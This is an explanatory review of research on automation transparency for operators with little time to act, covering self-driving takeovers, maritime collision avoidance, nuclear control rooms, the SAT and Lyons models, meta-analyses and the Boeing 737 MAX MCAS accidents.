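# Transparency of automated systems when operators have little time: driving, ship navigation and nuclear plant control

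## What transparency means for an operator with little time

Transparency means showing the operator of an automated system its current actions, the reasons for them and what it plans to do next. The operator, such as a driver, a ship's navigator or a member of a control-room crew, supervises the system and may have to step in. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, have long recommended transparency. But the information takes time to read, and some operators have only seconds or minutes to act.

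A car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver watches a video. The car reaches a situation it was not designed to handle. It sounds a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume control, and begins to slow down. The driver has to stop watching the video, find the problem on the road and steer or brake before the automation disengages. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes this sequence for "conditionally automated" driving, in which people may do other things while the car drives but must be ready to take over.

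A navigator on a ship with automatic collision avoidance sees the bow swing to starboard while several vessels are nearby. The system may be starting a sound manoeuvre around one of them, or it may have missed another vessel beyond that one. The navigator has to decide whether to let the turn continue. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues treat insight into the system's internal reasoning as something navigators need before they can supervise it.

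In a nuclear control room, a program carries out an operating procedure while the crew watch. The crew are supposed to notice if a step no longer suits the state of the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, put licensed crews in this situation in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room that runs on a model of the whole plant. Dedicated displays showed the crews what the program was doing.

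### Supervisory control and the out-of-the-loop problem

In all these cases, a machine handles the moment-to-moment work while the operator monitors it and takes over when it fails. Engineers call this supervisory control. According to *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, automation can relieve people of physical effort, but it often replaces manual control with monitoring, combining information and making decisions.

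People tend to be poor at tasks that do not demand constant interaction. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a 2025 study by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, traces this concern to an old hypothesis about "highway hypnosis". The mind drifts away from the task, and awareness of the situation decays and cannot be restored instantly. Researchers call a person in this condition "out of the loop".

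Better automation can make this problem worse, because as a system becomes more reliable, its supervisor pays less attention to it and becomes less able to intervene on the rare occasion when it fails. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, called this the automation conundrum. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) still treats it as a central difficulty for safety-critical systems. Slides hosted by NASA present a similar idea, Wickens and Sebok's 2016 "lumberjack analogy", in which a taller tree falls harder. More automation brings larger benefits when it works correctly and larger problems when it does not. According to the slides, transparency can reduce the damage because it supports the operator's awareness.

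That step assumes a particular reason why people fall out of the loop. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) recounts an older argument that this may happen because automation gives people too little information, and not necessarily because of automation itself. If so, a better display should help. But it will do little for a driver who is watching a video, and knowing what is wrong doesn't help someone who cannot act on it. Saghafian and colleagues therefore distinguish transparency from oversight, which requires both the power to intervene and enough knowledge to do so sensibly.

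### The basic terms

A ship altering course for a ferry crossing from starboard can illustrate the parts of transparency. A marker for the new heading shows what the system is doing. A label on the ferry, with how close the two vessels would otherwise have passed, shows why. A predicted track, including the point where the ship will rejoin its route, shows what the system will do next.

Explanation is the part of transparency that gives reasons. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration* (2023) describes a highly automated car that suddenly tells its driver to move into the opposite lane without saying why. According to the paper, most people would probably not comply. This is an illustration, not an experimental result, but it shows why a plan alone may fail to persuade.

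Operators may have other questions too. Saghafian and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Alonso and de la Puente, which lists questions that a transparent system should let people ask: why it did A instead of B, when it fails or succeeds, when they can trust it, and how they can correct its errors. Only the first is about the reasons for a particular decision. An operator could learn much of the rest in training, before being under time pressure.

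Some of the explanations operators read are also simplified, and may leave out something that matters in the case at hand. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish AI models that people can interpret directly from opaque ones, for which developers have to construct a simplified explanation afterwards, for instance by simplifying the model or estimating which inputs mattered most to its output.

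Situation awareness is an operator's own grasp of the situation. Endsley's standard model divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. A driver who looks up after a takeover request may see brake lights (level 1), realise that the lane is blocked (level 2) and judge that the car will reach the blockage before a gap opens in the next lane (level 3). Designers often organise the information a system discloses into similar levels, most prominently in the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. A good display helps an operator gain situation awareness, but an operator can have all the information on screen and still not understand it.

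Mental workload is the share of a person's attention and thinking capacity that a task uses. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes its relation to performance as an inverted U, in which people do best at moderate levels and make errors when they are bored by too little work or have too much. A reactor crew can face both extremes in a single shift, when a burst of alarms follows hours of steady operation. Transparency could raise or lower workload. As van de Merwe and colleagues note in their 2022 review, each added item is something more to process, but a crew that can see directly how the automation is performing may not have to work it out.

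Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice or action when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A crew that never interrupts an automatic procedure does not rely on it appropriately, and neither does one that halts it at every surprise. A rise in trust is weak evidence in favour of a display, because people may also trust the system more when it is wrong. An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps people tell whether the system is right, for example whether a car is telling its driver to change lanes because there is a stationary lorry ahead or because it has misread a shadow.

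### Two opposite meanings of "transparency"

"Transparency" also has a second, nearly opposite meaning. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir call the first meaning "seeing-into" transparency, where the automation is made visible so that its supervisor can understand it. The second is "seeing-through" transparency, where the operator doesn't notice the automation. In the remote control of robots, for example, a good system has so little delay and such natural feedback that the operator seems to handle distant objects directly.

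The second approach has worked in some cases. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe point to electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of traction during braking and steering. They see little technical reason to show drivers its inner workings. Hidden automation can also fail badly, as it did in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. To reduce the confusion of terms, they revive an older word, "apparency", for seeing into a system, but most researchers still say "transparency". From here on, transparency means seeing into a system, and "seeing-through design" means automation that works unnoticed in the background.

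### How much time operators have

The time budget runs from the first sign that a person must act to the last moment when acting still works. The operator must notice, understand, decide and act within that time. Transparency most directly affects the time to comprehension, which is how long the operator needs to understand what the system has decided and plans to do. But reading the display also uses part of the budget.

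Liang and colleagues give figures for cars, and Wróbel and colleagues give figures for ships. The nearest equivalent for reactors is a design rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) writes for its inspectors.

| Setting | Time budget | Time people take | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5–15 seconds recommended; 7 seconds common in experiments | 2.7 seconds on average to the first deliberate input | Review of 100 articles (Liang and colleagues) |
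| Ship | 10.3 minutes in the latest emergency call; 8.1 minutes in the most stressful one | About 3 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Captains' recollections (Wróbel and colleagues) |
| Reactor | About 30 minutes before safety may depend on the crew | Varies with the event and the plant | Design rule (ONR) |

Drivers usually have a budget of seven seconds to take over, in which a car at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 230 metres. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis that found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, well within that budget, but the averages of the individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest. Takeover time is also measured only up to the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters usually define as turning the steering wheel more than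 two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. A driver can do either without having grasped the situation. One of the experiments under review, from 2013, found low situation awareness in drivers with a seven-second budget. Saghafian and colleagues, citing a 2019 review, report that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task, nearly four times the usual budget.

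Designers can make room for an explanation by warning the driver earlier, but only up to a point. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of six seconds, more than twice the takeover time. Beyond that, the benefits level off and new problems appear. For example, a driver who gets a request long before there is anything to see may dismiss it as a false alarm.

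Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners, people with a captain's licence, about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. They reasoned that, for the captain, a ship under a junior officer's command is already an autonomous system, because it runs without the captain until something happens that requires one. The respondents said they needed about three minutes to arrive and understand the situation, both in ordinary emergencies and in the most stressful ones of their careers. The time available fell from 10.3 minutes in the ordinary emergencies to 8.1 minutes in the most stressful ones.

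These numbers depend on memory, and the sample is small. They also describe a different job from that of a navigator on watch who is supervising automation. That navigator doesn't have to get to the bridge but may have no colleague to explain what has happened. This could be a serious loss, because 27 of the 37 respondents who described their most stressful call rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 said the same of the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment. A ship also travels far in a few minutes. At 18 knots, it covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes.

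For reactors, ONR expects designers to provide enough automatic protection that no human action is necessary for safety during roughly the first thirty minutes after the control room learns that a safety system is needed. The rule covers the accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand, and operators may still act earlier to reinforce the protection. The figure reflects the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes at the start of an event, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand. ONR says it does not come from an analysis of how long crews need.

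The reference levels of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, which ONR treats as good practice, require a justification for any action on which the design depends before the half hour is up. They also require clear written procedures for that action, which crews must practise regularly in a full-scope simulator. The half hour is therefore partly for diagnosing the event and finding the right place in a prepared response. It does not start again whenever new information arrives, so a crew watching an automatic procedure later in the same event may have to judge a doubtful step in far less than thirty minutes.

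Captains and drivers used similar shares of the time they had. The captains took three minutes, between 30 and 40 per cent of their available time, and the drivers took 2.7 of their seven seconds, or close to 40 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the captains reported when they understood the situation, whereas the drivers were timed until they first acted. Still, the captains had minutes left to question the system's plan, which is hardly possible in the four seconds left to a driver.

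### Two views of what to show

One response to these constraints is to show operators the system's reasoning. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), presents transparency as an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision. On this view, operators with little time benefit most, because if they can see why a ship is turning, they don't have to work it out from the radar. The hope is that operators can keep the benefits of automation and lose less of their ability to step in, with few drawbacks.

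The opposing view is that designers should show less. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe expect that a radical application of the seeing-into principle to advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) added layers of information to a collision-avoidance display. Participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen next, but the researchers also saw a tendency towards passive decisions.

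Neither position had much direct support in these three settings when researchers first gathered the evidence. The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 controlled experiments published up to January 2021. More than half concerned military tasks, two concerned automated cars, one a nuclear plant and none a ship. Linköping University's research project *Explain yourself* began in January 2022 with a similar observation, that designers had little guidance on explanations for safety-critical work, where the time to act is often short.

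The two views lead to different predictions about the same display. If the first is correct, a navigator who sees the reason for a turn should catch more of the system's mistakes without taking longer. If the second is correct, seeing the reason should slow the navigator down or make a wrong turn seem justified.

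## The case for showing the system's reasoning

A ship's collision-avoidance system may begin a turn without having detected a nearby vessel. If a display marks every vessel the system has detected, the navigator can compare the marks with the view from the window and notice that one is missing. Without the marks, the navigator has to guess at the system's reasons or wait for the ship's track to reveal them, which leaves less time to correct a mistake. Van de Merwe and colleagues argue more generally that operators who cannot see into a system may decide badly when to use it and when to take over.

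Disclosure should also help operators predict what the system will do next. Christoffersen and Woods argued in 2002 that automation should show changes in its state as they happen. Operators who follow these changes can anticipate how the situation will develop and notice abnormal patterns early.

Supporters also expect disclosure to help people trust a system as much as it deserves. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) summarises Lee and See's 2004 recommendations that designers show a system's past performance, its purpose and the intermediate steps of its process. Lee and See considered appropriate trust more important than high trust.

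Disclosure could also save time. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite research on "strategic conformance", the degree to which a system processes information as a person would. This research suggests that people accept proposals from a system with high conformance more often and respond to them faster, because they spend less effort working out what the system is doing. Operators with little time need to respond quickly, but accepting more proposals is an improvement only if the proposals are right.

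Supporters of transparency do not claim that every display will have these effects. In *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, a talk to a Norwegian human-factors forum, van de Merwe (2023) warned that information can get lost in clutter and that designers may fail to integrate it with the rest of the display.

### The SAT model

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory gave designers a way to organise what a system should disclose. They published the SAT model in 2014. It combines Endsley's three levels of situation awareness with a framework from AI research that describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions. Boyce and colleagues define the levels as follows:

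- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and any plan of action it already has.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning that led the agent to choose one option over another, given the opportunities and constraints in its environment.
- Level 3 covers the agent's expected future state and the uncertainty about what may occur, so that the operator can see the likely consequences of each option.

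Despite the matching numbers, the SAT levels describe what is on the display, whereas Endsley's describe what the operator has grasped.

Suppose a ground robot accompanying a squad of soldiers recommends the longer of two routes to a village. (The example is invented, but the symbols come from the display that Boyce and colleagues tested.) With level 1 alone, the soldier in charge sees the village, the recommended route and a yellow battery icon, which means the robot's charge is moderate. The soldier knows what the robot proposes but has no way to judge it, and the short route looks better on the map.

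Level 2 adds a red zone across the short route, where the robot predicts enemy shelling, and a green zone along the longer route, where communications are reliable. The soldier can now check the reasons for the robot's recommendation against other information. If a patrol has just reported that the enemy guns have left, the soldier can tell that the recommendation is based on outdated information.

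Level 3 adds a second battery icon, in red, for the predicted charge on arrival. The shelling zone also becomes fainter to show that the danger there is uncertain. The soldier can now see that the robot would nearly exhaust its battery to avoid a danger that may not exist. This is a much better basis for a decision than a line on a map, but it requires the soldier to read two battery icons, two zones and a difference in shading.

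In the example, each level includes the ones below it. All the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed were cumulative in this way, comparing less information with more, although researchers have not always agreed on what belongs at which level. When time is short, a driver might do best with a projection alone, but cumulative experiments cannot test this because they show projections only together with all the lower-level information.

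### Lyons's two-way model

The SAT model concerns what the machine shows the person. Lyons's 2013 human-robot transparency model covers both what the automation should convey about itself ("robot-to-human" factors) and the information it should have about the person it works with ("robot-of-human" factors). Lyons wanted the person and the automation to share awareness and intent.

The second group of factors could be important in a takeover, though it is easy to overlook. A car that detects its driver watching a video could alert the driver earlier, or state the hazard first and give its reasons later. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over, which requires this kind of information.

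Researchers have hardly tested this part of the model. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used the SAT model and only one used Lyons's. In that experiment, an automated car's display showed when the automated mode was available, what the car detected, what it was doing and why, all of which is information about the car. The evidence that follows is therefore almost entirely about disclosure from machine to person.

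### An agent that was wrong in three missions out of eight

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues, 2016) provides some of the best early support for the argument. Participants played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles and gave them orders through a computer interface to complete missions. For each mission, an intelligent agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative.

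Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block. In three missions per block, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A participant who always followed the agent would therefore have been wrong in nine of the 24 missions.

Performance, trust and perceived usability improved as transparency increased. Response times did not increase, and neither did workload, whether rated by participants or measured objectively. The researchers contrasted this with previous studies, in which more transparency had improved performance and the calibration of trust but had also raised workload and slowed responses. They concluded that transparency could make people more effective without additional drawbacks.

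The set-up favoured transparency because the agent's mistakes came from facts outside its reasoning. A participant who knew what the commander wanted could compare that with the agent's reasons and see what was missing. An error inside the agent's calculations might be much harder to find in the reasons it gives, because the error may have shaped them.

The agent was also right only 62.5 per cent of the time, and few shipowners would let such an unreliable system steer. Some evidence suggests that transparency helps most when a system often fails. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, also with unmanned vehicles. More transparency raised accuracy and made people less likely to reject good advice when the automation was 65 per cent reliable, but not when it was 90 per cent reliable.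 Short saw a similar trend in two experiments in which 208 and 163 participants decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow. Two other experiments that Short discusses did not find that the effect of transparency depended on reliability, so the pattern is far from certain. If it holds, the benefit that Mercado and colleagues measured would be smaller for systems that seldom fail, which people find hardest to supervise.

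### An early Army study with no clear benefit

A year before, Boyce and colleagues had tested displays based on the SAT model and found much less. Forty-five students watched a simulated ground vehicle, the "autonomous squad member", move through terrain with a squad of soldiers. One group of 15 saw only four icons for the vehicle's current resources, such as battery and communications. A second group also saw the zones that would help or endanger it. A third group saw all of this plus the vehicle's projected resources and its uncertainty about the zones. The students answered questions at intervals about what the vehicle was doing.

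The researchers compared the three groups on four questions that participants could answer from any of the displays. Average scores were 78, 78 and 76 per cent. The display had a statistically significant effect when all four questions were tested together (p = 0.014), but follow-up tests showed no significant difference on any single question. Workload, measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, averaged 38, 37 and 41, and these differences weren't significant either.

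This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it first appears. Boyce and colleagues left out of the comparison the questions that the first group's display could not answer, because they thought counting them would be unfair to that group. One of these was why the vehicle's resources had fallen, and level 2 is supposed to convey such reasons. The first group scored 31 per cent on it, and the other two scored 86 and 79 per cent. The four remaining questions mostly tested whether the extra information made people lose track of the vehicle's current state, and there was no sign that it did. The researchers also warned that with 15 people per group, their experiment was best treated as a pilot study.

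Showing projections and uncertainty helped less. The second and third groups did not differ even on questions that could be answered only from their displays. Trust rose during the session only in the second group, which saw reasons but no projections. When the researchers asked the third group which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 named the icons for current status. None named the predicted status or the markings for uncertainty. They had apparently fallen back on the simplest information available. However, they only had to watch and answer questions, so they had little use for a forecast because they had no decisions to make.

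### What 17 experiments found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles published since 2000. They found 1,714 results and kept 59 after a first screening and 17 after a full reading. To qualify, an experiment had to compare degrees of transparency in a safety-critical setting and measure situation awareness, workload or performance. The oldest qualifying experiment was from 2014. The studies reported their statistics too unevenly for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so they compared the direction of the results and grouped them by the operator's task.

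In six of the studies, participants responded to proposals by choosing between plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, accepting or rejecting advice on keeping aircraft apart, or checking suggested landing sites for flights that could not reach their destination. These studies gave the most consistent support for showing the system's reasoning. Three found that with more transparency, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones, while one found no effect. None found a change in workload. Only one measured situation awareness, which improved when researchers tested participants' knowledge of the situation but not when participants rated their own awareness.

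In another five studies, participants supervised automation and intervened when necessary, which is closer to the work of a navigator or a reactor crew. The reviewers saw a moderately positive relation between transparency and awareness, workload and performance. In experiments with unmanned aircraft, for example, operators were more aware of the situation and reported less workload when the display showed an aircraft's past, present and projected flight path. But the results varied with the kind of automation. Licensed reactor crews in the experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson benefited from transparency about automatic functions tied to single pieces of equipment. When the automation ran the whole plant start-up and separate displays showed its activities, the crews noticed fewer deviations in the process and verified less information. The reviewers suggest that the crews may not have had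 enough capacity to monitor both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

Extra text did not always help supervisors. In one study, a robot explained that it had detected an obstacle on one side and was therefore turning to the other. Adding that the turn was meant to avoid a collision did not improve participants' awareness, presumably because they had already worked that out. In another comparison, more transparency raised workload, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

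In the other six studies, participants only had to monitor, so there was almost no data on their performance. The results were unclear. Both experiments with self-driving vehicles belong to this group. No one had to take control, so they don't show whether an explanation helps a driver with seven seconds left.

There are reasons for caution about the positive results too. Twelve of the 17 studies tested non-experts, often university students, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants. Only five measured awareness, workload and performance together, which makes it hard to check the central step in the argument, that people perform better because they understand the system better. Operators might just as well get more answers right because the display points to the relevant facts.

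### The size of the effect

In 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens produced a statistical meta-analysis of transparency, combining the results of many experiments into an average effect. According to Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, they covered 81 studies but did not specify the basis for comparing them. What counted as transparency varied widely across the studies. It could be an explanation of how the system works, the system's confidence in its own prediction, or the raw data behind it.

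Short, whose thesis Wickens co-supervised, reports the main effect sizes. An effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

| Effect of more transparency on | All tasks | Routine tasks | Recovery when automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Taken at face value, the overall figures strongly support the argument, because people with more transparency made far fewer errors. The results are less encouraging when routine tasks are separated from failures. This division differs from the one between proposals and supervision, and it is more relevant to emergencies because an operator is there mainly to handle automation failures. During failures, the reduction in errors was less than half as large as in routine work, while trust and dependence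 rose more.

The rise in dependence is hard to interpret because an average across many different tasks cannot separate two possible causes. Operators who understand why a system failed may sensibly go back to using it afterwards. They may also have kept relying on it while it was failing, which is the danger that experiments on complacency examine.

Rajabiyazdi thought that researchers were combining experiments too different to compare. Rajabiyazdi searched 660 articles, plus 629 from reference lists, and found 46 eligible experiments, all randomised controlled trials that disclosed information about automation in uncertain situations. Rajabiyazdi then grouped them by how many types of information they added. One analysis covered ten studies that tested the effect of adding one type, such as the automation's status. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi writes that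 these ten studies do not show that transparency improves task performance on average.

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues also found no evidence that showing a machine-learning aid's reasoning improved performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the aid. In their experiment, 24 chemical engineering students estimated the condition of parts in a hydraulic system with the help of an aid that displayed the weight of each input, its decision rules, or both.

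The two meta-analyses are compatible. Ten studies can easily miss a real effect, especially one that varies a lot from task to task, so failing to find an average benefit doesn't show that there is none. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet checked the studies for quality or for publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results more readily than null ones. But the stricter comparison is closer to the decision a designer usually faces, which is whether to add one particular item to a display. An average over 81 mixed studies is little help with that decision. Rajabiyazdi concluded that there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle".

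### Whether disclosure costs time

Supporters of transparency make fairly modest claims about response time. Mercado and colleagues report that it did not increase with transparency, while Van de Merwe and colleagues report a moderately positive relationship between transparency and how quickly people responded to events and proposals.

The evidence on whether transparency helps people respond to a system's proposals is mixed. In the 2022 review, people responded faster with more transparency in two studies, more slowly in one, and at about the same speed in a fourth. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* reports a later experiment with unmanned vehicles in which participants with higher transparency decided faster and more accurately whether to agree with the automation, and had a lower workload.

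Operators could also be deciding faster because they check less. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that transparency shortened decisions and reduced how often people verified the automation's advice. The airline pilots in the 2022 review likewise verified proposed plans less often when the system was more transparent. Skipping a check saves time with no downside if the display already contains what operators would have looked up, but mistakes get through more easily if they skip it because the explanation sounds plausible.

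The review contains some direct evidence that transparency helps people supervising automated systems act sooner. Reactor crews responded sooner to upsets when transparency concerned individual pieces of equipment, and operators of unmanned aircraft began evasive manoeuvres earlier. These results are more relevant to the argument than studies in which operators answered a system's proposals, because the operators had to notice a problem while other things were going on. Someone answering a proposal knows that a decision is due and where to look for the reasons, whereas a navigator supervising a turn has to notice that there is something to decide, and a driver watching a video must first look up.

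## The case for showing less

A driver who looks up from a video has to look at the road first, and an explanation on a screen competes for that attention. This is the most familiar reason for showing operators less. The other two are that some functions never need a person's help and that some situations change faster than anyone could explain them. The three arguments are independent and support somewhat different designs.

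### Limited attention

An operator has to keep track of both the automation and whatever it controls, and information about the automation helps directly with only the first. A navigator who understands the autopilot perfectly can still run aground, and one who spends ten seconds reading why the ship is turning isn't watching other traffic during that time. Skraaning and colleagues warn that seeing-into transparency may distract operators from their core tasks in this way, citing a 2009 reactor-simulator experiment.

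Designers can easily underestimate how much work extra information creates if they consider one item at a time. A ship's bridge might have a dozen automatic functions. A panel showing the reasons for each function's actions could look useful on its own, but the navigator would have a dozen panels to search. The panels would add to the navigator's work on every watch, but would help mostly on the rare occasions when a function goes wrong.

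Designers have to weigh the attention that a display takes up against the work it saves, such as working out from the radar why a ship is turning. The case for saving attention by showing less is therefore strongest for information that the operator would never have looked for, such as how the autopilot adjusts the rudder to each wave.

### Functions that need no help

Electronic stability control counters a slide, typically by braking individual wheels while the driver keeps steering. Skraaning and colleagues say it saves thousands of lives worldwide every year.

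A driver could do nothing useful with a display of how the system handles a slide, because the slide is over before anyone could read about it and the driver has no decision to approve or reject. The display would be pointless even if it took no attention, so this objection is separate from the one about how much attention information takes.

Leaving the driver uninformed is safe only if the function never needs the driver's help. If the driver sometimes had to notice that stability control was braking the wrong wheel and switch it off, hiding what the system was doing would be dangerous.

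### Environments that outrun explanation

In 2019, Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, argued that transparency itself breaks down when the environment becomes too complex. They discuss three causes:

- Time pressure leaves less time to give an explanation and to understand it. A machine can keep up with the pace of events well after a person no longer can.
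- A machine may be able to predict events that look random to a person. The mathematical model behind the prediction is often hard to explain, and a forecast that contradicts what the person can see may cause surprise or distrust.
- As the number of vessels, vehicles or other objects grows, the person has to hold more of them in mind to follow the machine's reasoning.

All three increase the amount of information that has to pass from machine to person each second, but people can't absorb it any faster. Some of it therefore has to be compressed or left out, even if faster computers can produce explanations sooner.

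Scali and Macredie prefer to compress the information. They imagine a human pilot driving a vehicle while an artificial navigator chooses the order in which to visit a series of points. When there are few points, the navigator shows the exact position of each one and the planned order. When new points arrive too quickly for the pilot to follow, the navigator switches to a map of how densely the points are spread, plus the exact position of the next one. The pilot must have practised with both kinds of map, and the switch between them must be obvious.

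This is a proposal without experimental data, and the authors acknowledge that compression removes detail. On a ship, the navigator could need that detail. If a shaded area labelled "heavy traffic" replaced separate marks for each vessel, the navigator could not see that the system had missed one. The argument shows that a full explanation will sometimes be impossible, but not that a shortened one will be good enough to supervise with.

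### Glass, translucent and black boxes

The three arguments allow for designs that show some information but not all of it. In a 2020 report for Idaho National Laboratory, Skraaning and colleagues sort designs into three "boxes" and describe three depths of understanding that operators of future nuclear plants might have. The two lists correspond closely. The last column below applies them to an invented example, a ship turning to avoid a ferry.

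| Design | Operator's understanding | What a navigator might see |
|---|---|---|
| Glass box | Full: a deep grasp of how the automation works inside | Every detected vessel, the predicted passing distances and the rule that requires the turn |
| Translucent box | Attainable: a simplified rationale for what the automation does | A short message that the ship is turning for the ferry |
| Black box | Minimal: the automation goes unnoticed | The new heading |

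The SAT model and Lyons's model are examples of the glass-box approach. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues did not think the evidence for the SAT model was good enough to guide design. Displays based on it differed too much from one another, and the results for workload and situation awareness were weak or inconsistent. They also point out that a glass box need not have any controls.

The term "black box" covers two different cases. Engineers can fully model some control systems, such as the fly-by-wire electronics that turn a pilot's movements into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces, and they hide the details because the systems are robust. Deep-learning systems are opaque even to the people who build them. Only the first case is seeing-through design. Being unable to explain a deep-learning system does not show that operators can safely ignore how it works.

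The translucent box was the new idea in the report, and its authors knew of no worked-out method for designing one. The report suggests looking at how people work with a butler, a horse or a hunting dog, whose behaviour they can anticipate without knowing everything it is thinking. This could suit an operator with little time. The report describes attainable understanding as a way for operators to justify the automation's actions and build trust in it, but a short, plausible reason can also build trust in a wrong action. The report lists the risks of giving operators information on a need-to-know basis as an open question.

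### A hidden function on the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of a black box is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the aircraft stalls. MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle was high so that the aircraft would meet certification rules and handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need new simulator training.

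The official account of the first crash, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, is KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). KNKT is Indonesia's transport safety committee. Its investigators describe a chain of events that began with a replacement sensor:

1. The angle-of-attack sensor on the left side of the aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. A mechanic's test after installation should have revealed this.
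2. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On this flight it used the left one.
3. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When the crew retracted the flaps after take-off, it responded to the false reading by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. This also reset MCAS.
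5. Five seconds later the sensor still read too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again. If the pilots had not fully reversed the previous movement, the new one added to it. Two full movements without correction were enough to reach the nose-down limit.

After the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, MCAS activated more than 20 times in just over five minutes. The captain kept control by trimming the nose back up. He then handed over to the first officer without mentioning how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little. The force needed to hold the nose up with the control column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

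The pilots' manuals and training had not mentioned MCAS, and no indicator showed when it was active. The pilots also lacked a message that appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which had been standard on new 737s of the previous generation since 2006. Because of a software error, the message worked on the MAX only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, and only about 20 per cent of airlines had. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

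The crew had plenty of other information. The left control column shook from the moment of take-off to warn of a stall, although the aircraft was not close to stalling. Messages showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, so the first officer searched for the checklist for unreliable airspeed and was still working through it minutes later. The checklist for a "runaway" stabiliser would have helped, but that term means one that moves continuously, and this one kept stopping and starting. A wheel beside the pilots' seats turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but KNKT thinks the noise of the shaking column may have masked its sound.

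The accident gives some support to both sides. The crew lacked the one fact that would have explained the others, and the excess alerts made it harder to work out. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but it took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations of MCAS to find this solution. An engineer had briefed them on the sensor repair, which may have helped.

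A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019. ENA (2022), Ethiopia's state news agency, reports the official finding that the aircraft's left sensor failed immediately after take-off and sent faulty data to the flight controls. Boeing had already issued a bulletin telling pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if a faulty sensor caused the nose to trim down, but this written guidance did not prevent the crash. Investigators disagree about how much the pilots' response contributed. According to Flightradar24, MCAS activation is the sole probable cause in the Ethiopian report, while NTSB (2023), the US accident investigator, objected that the report included too little about human performance.

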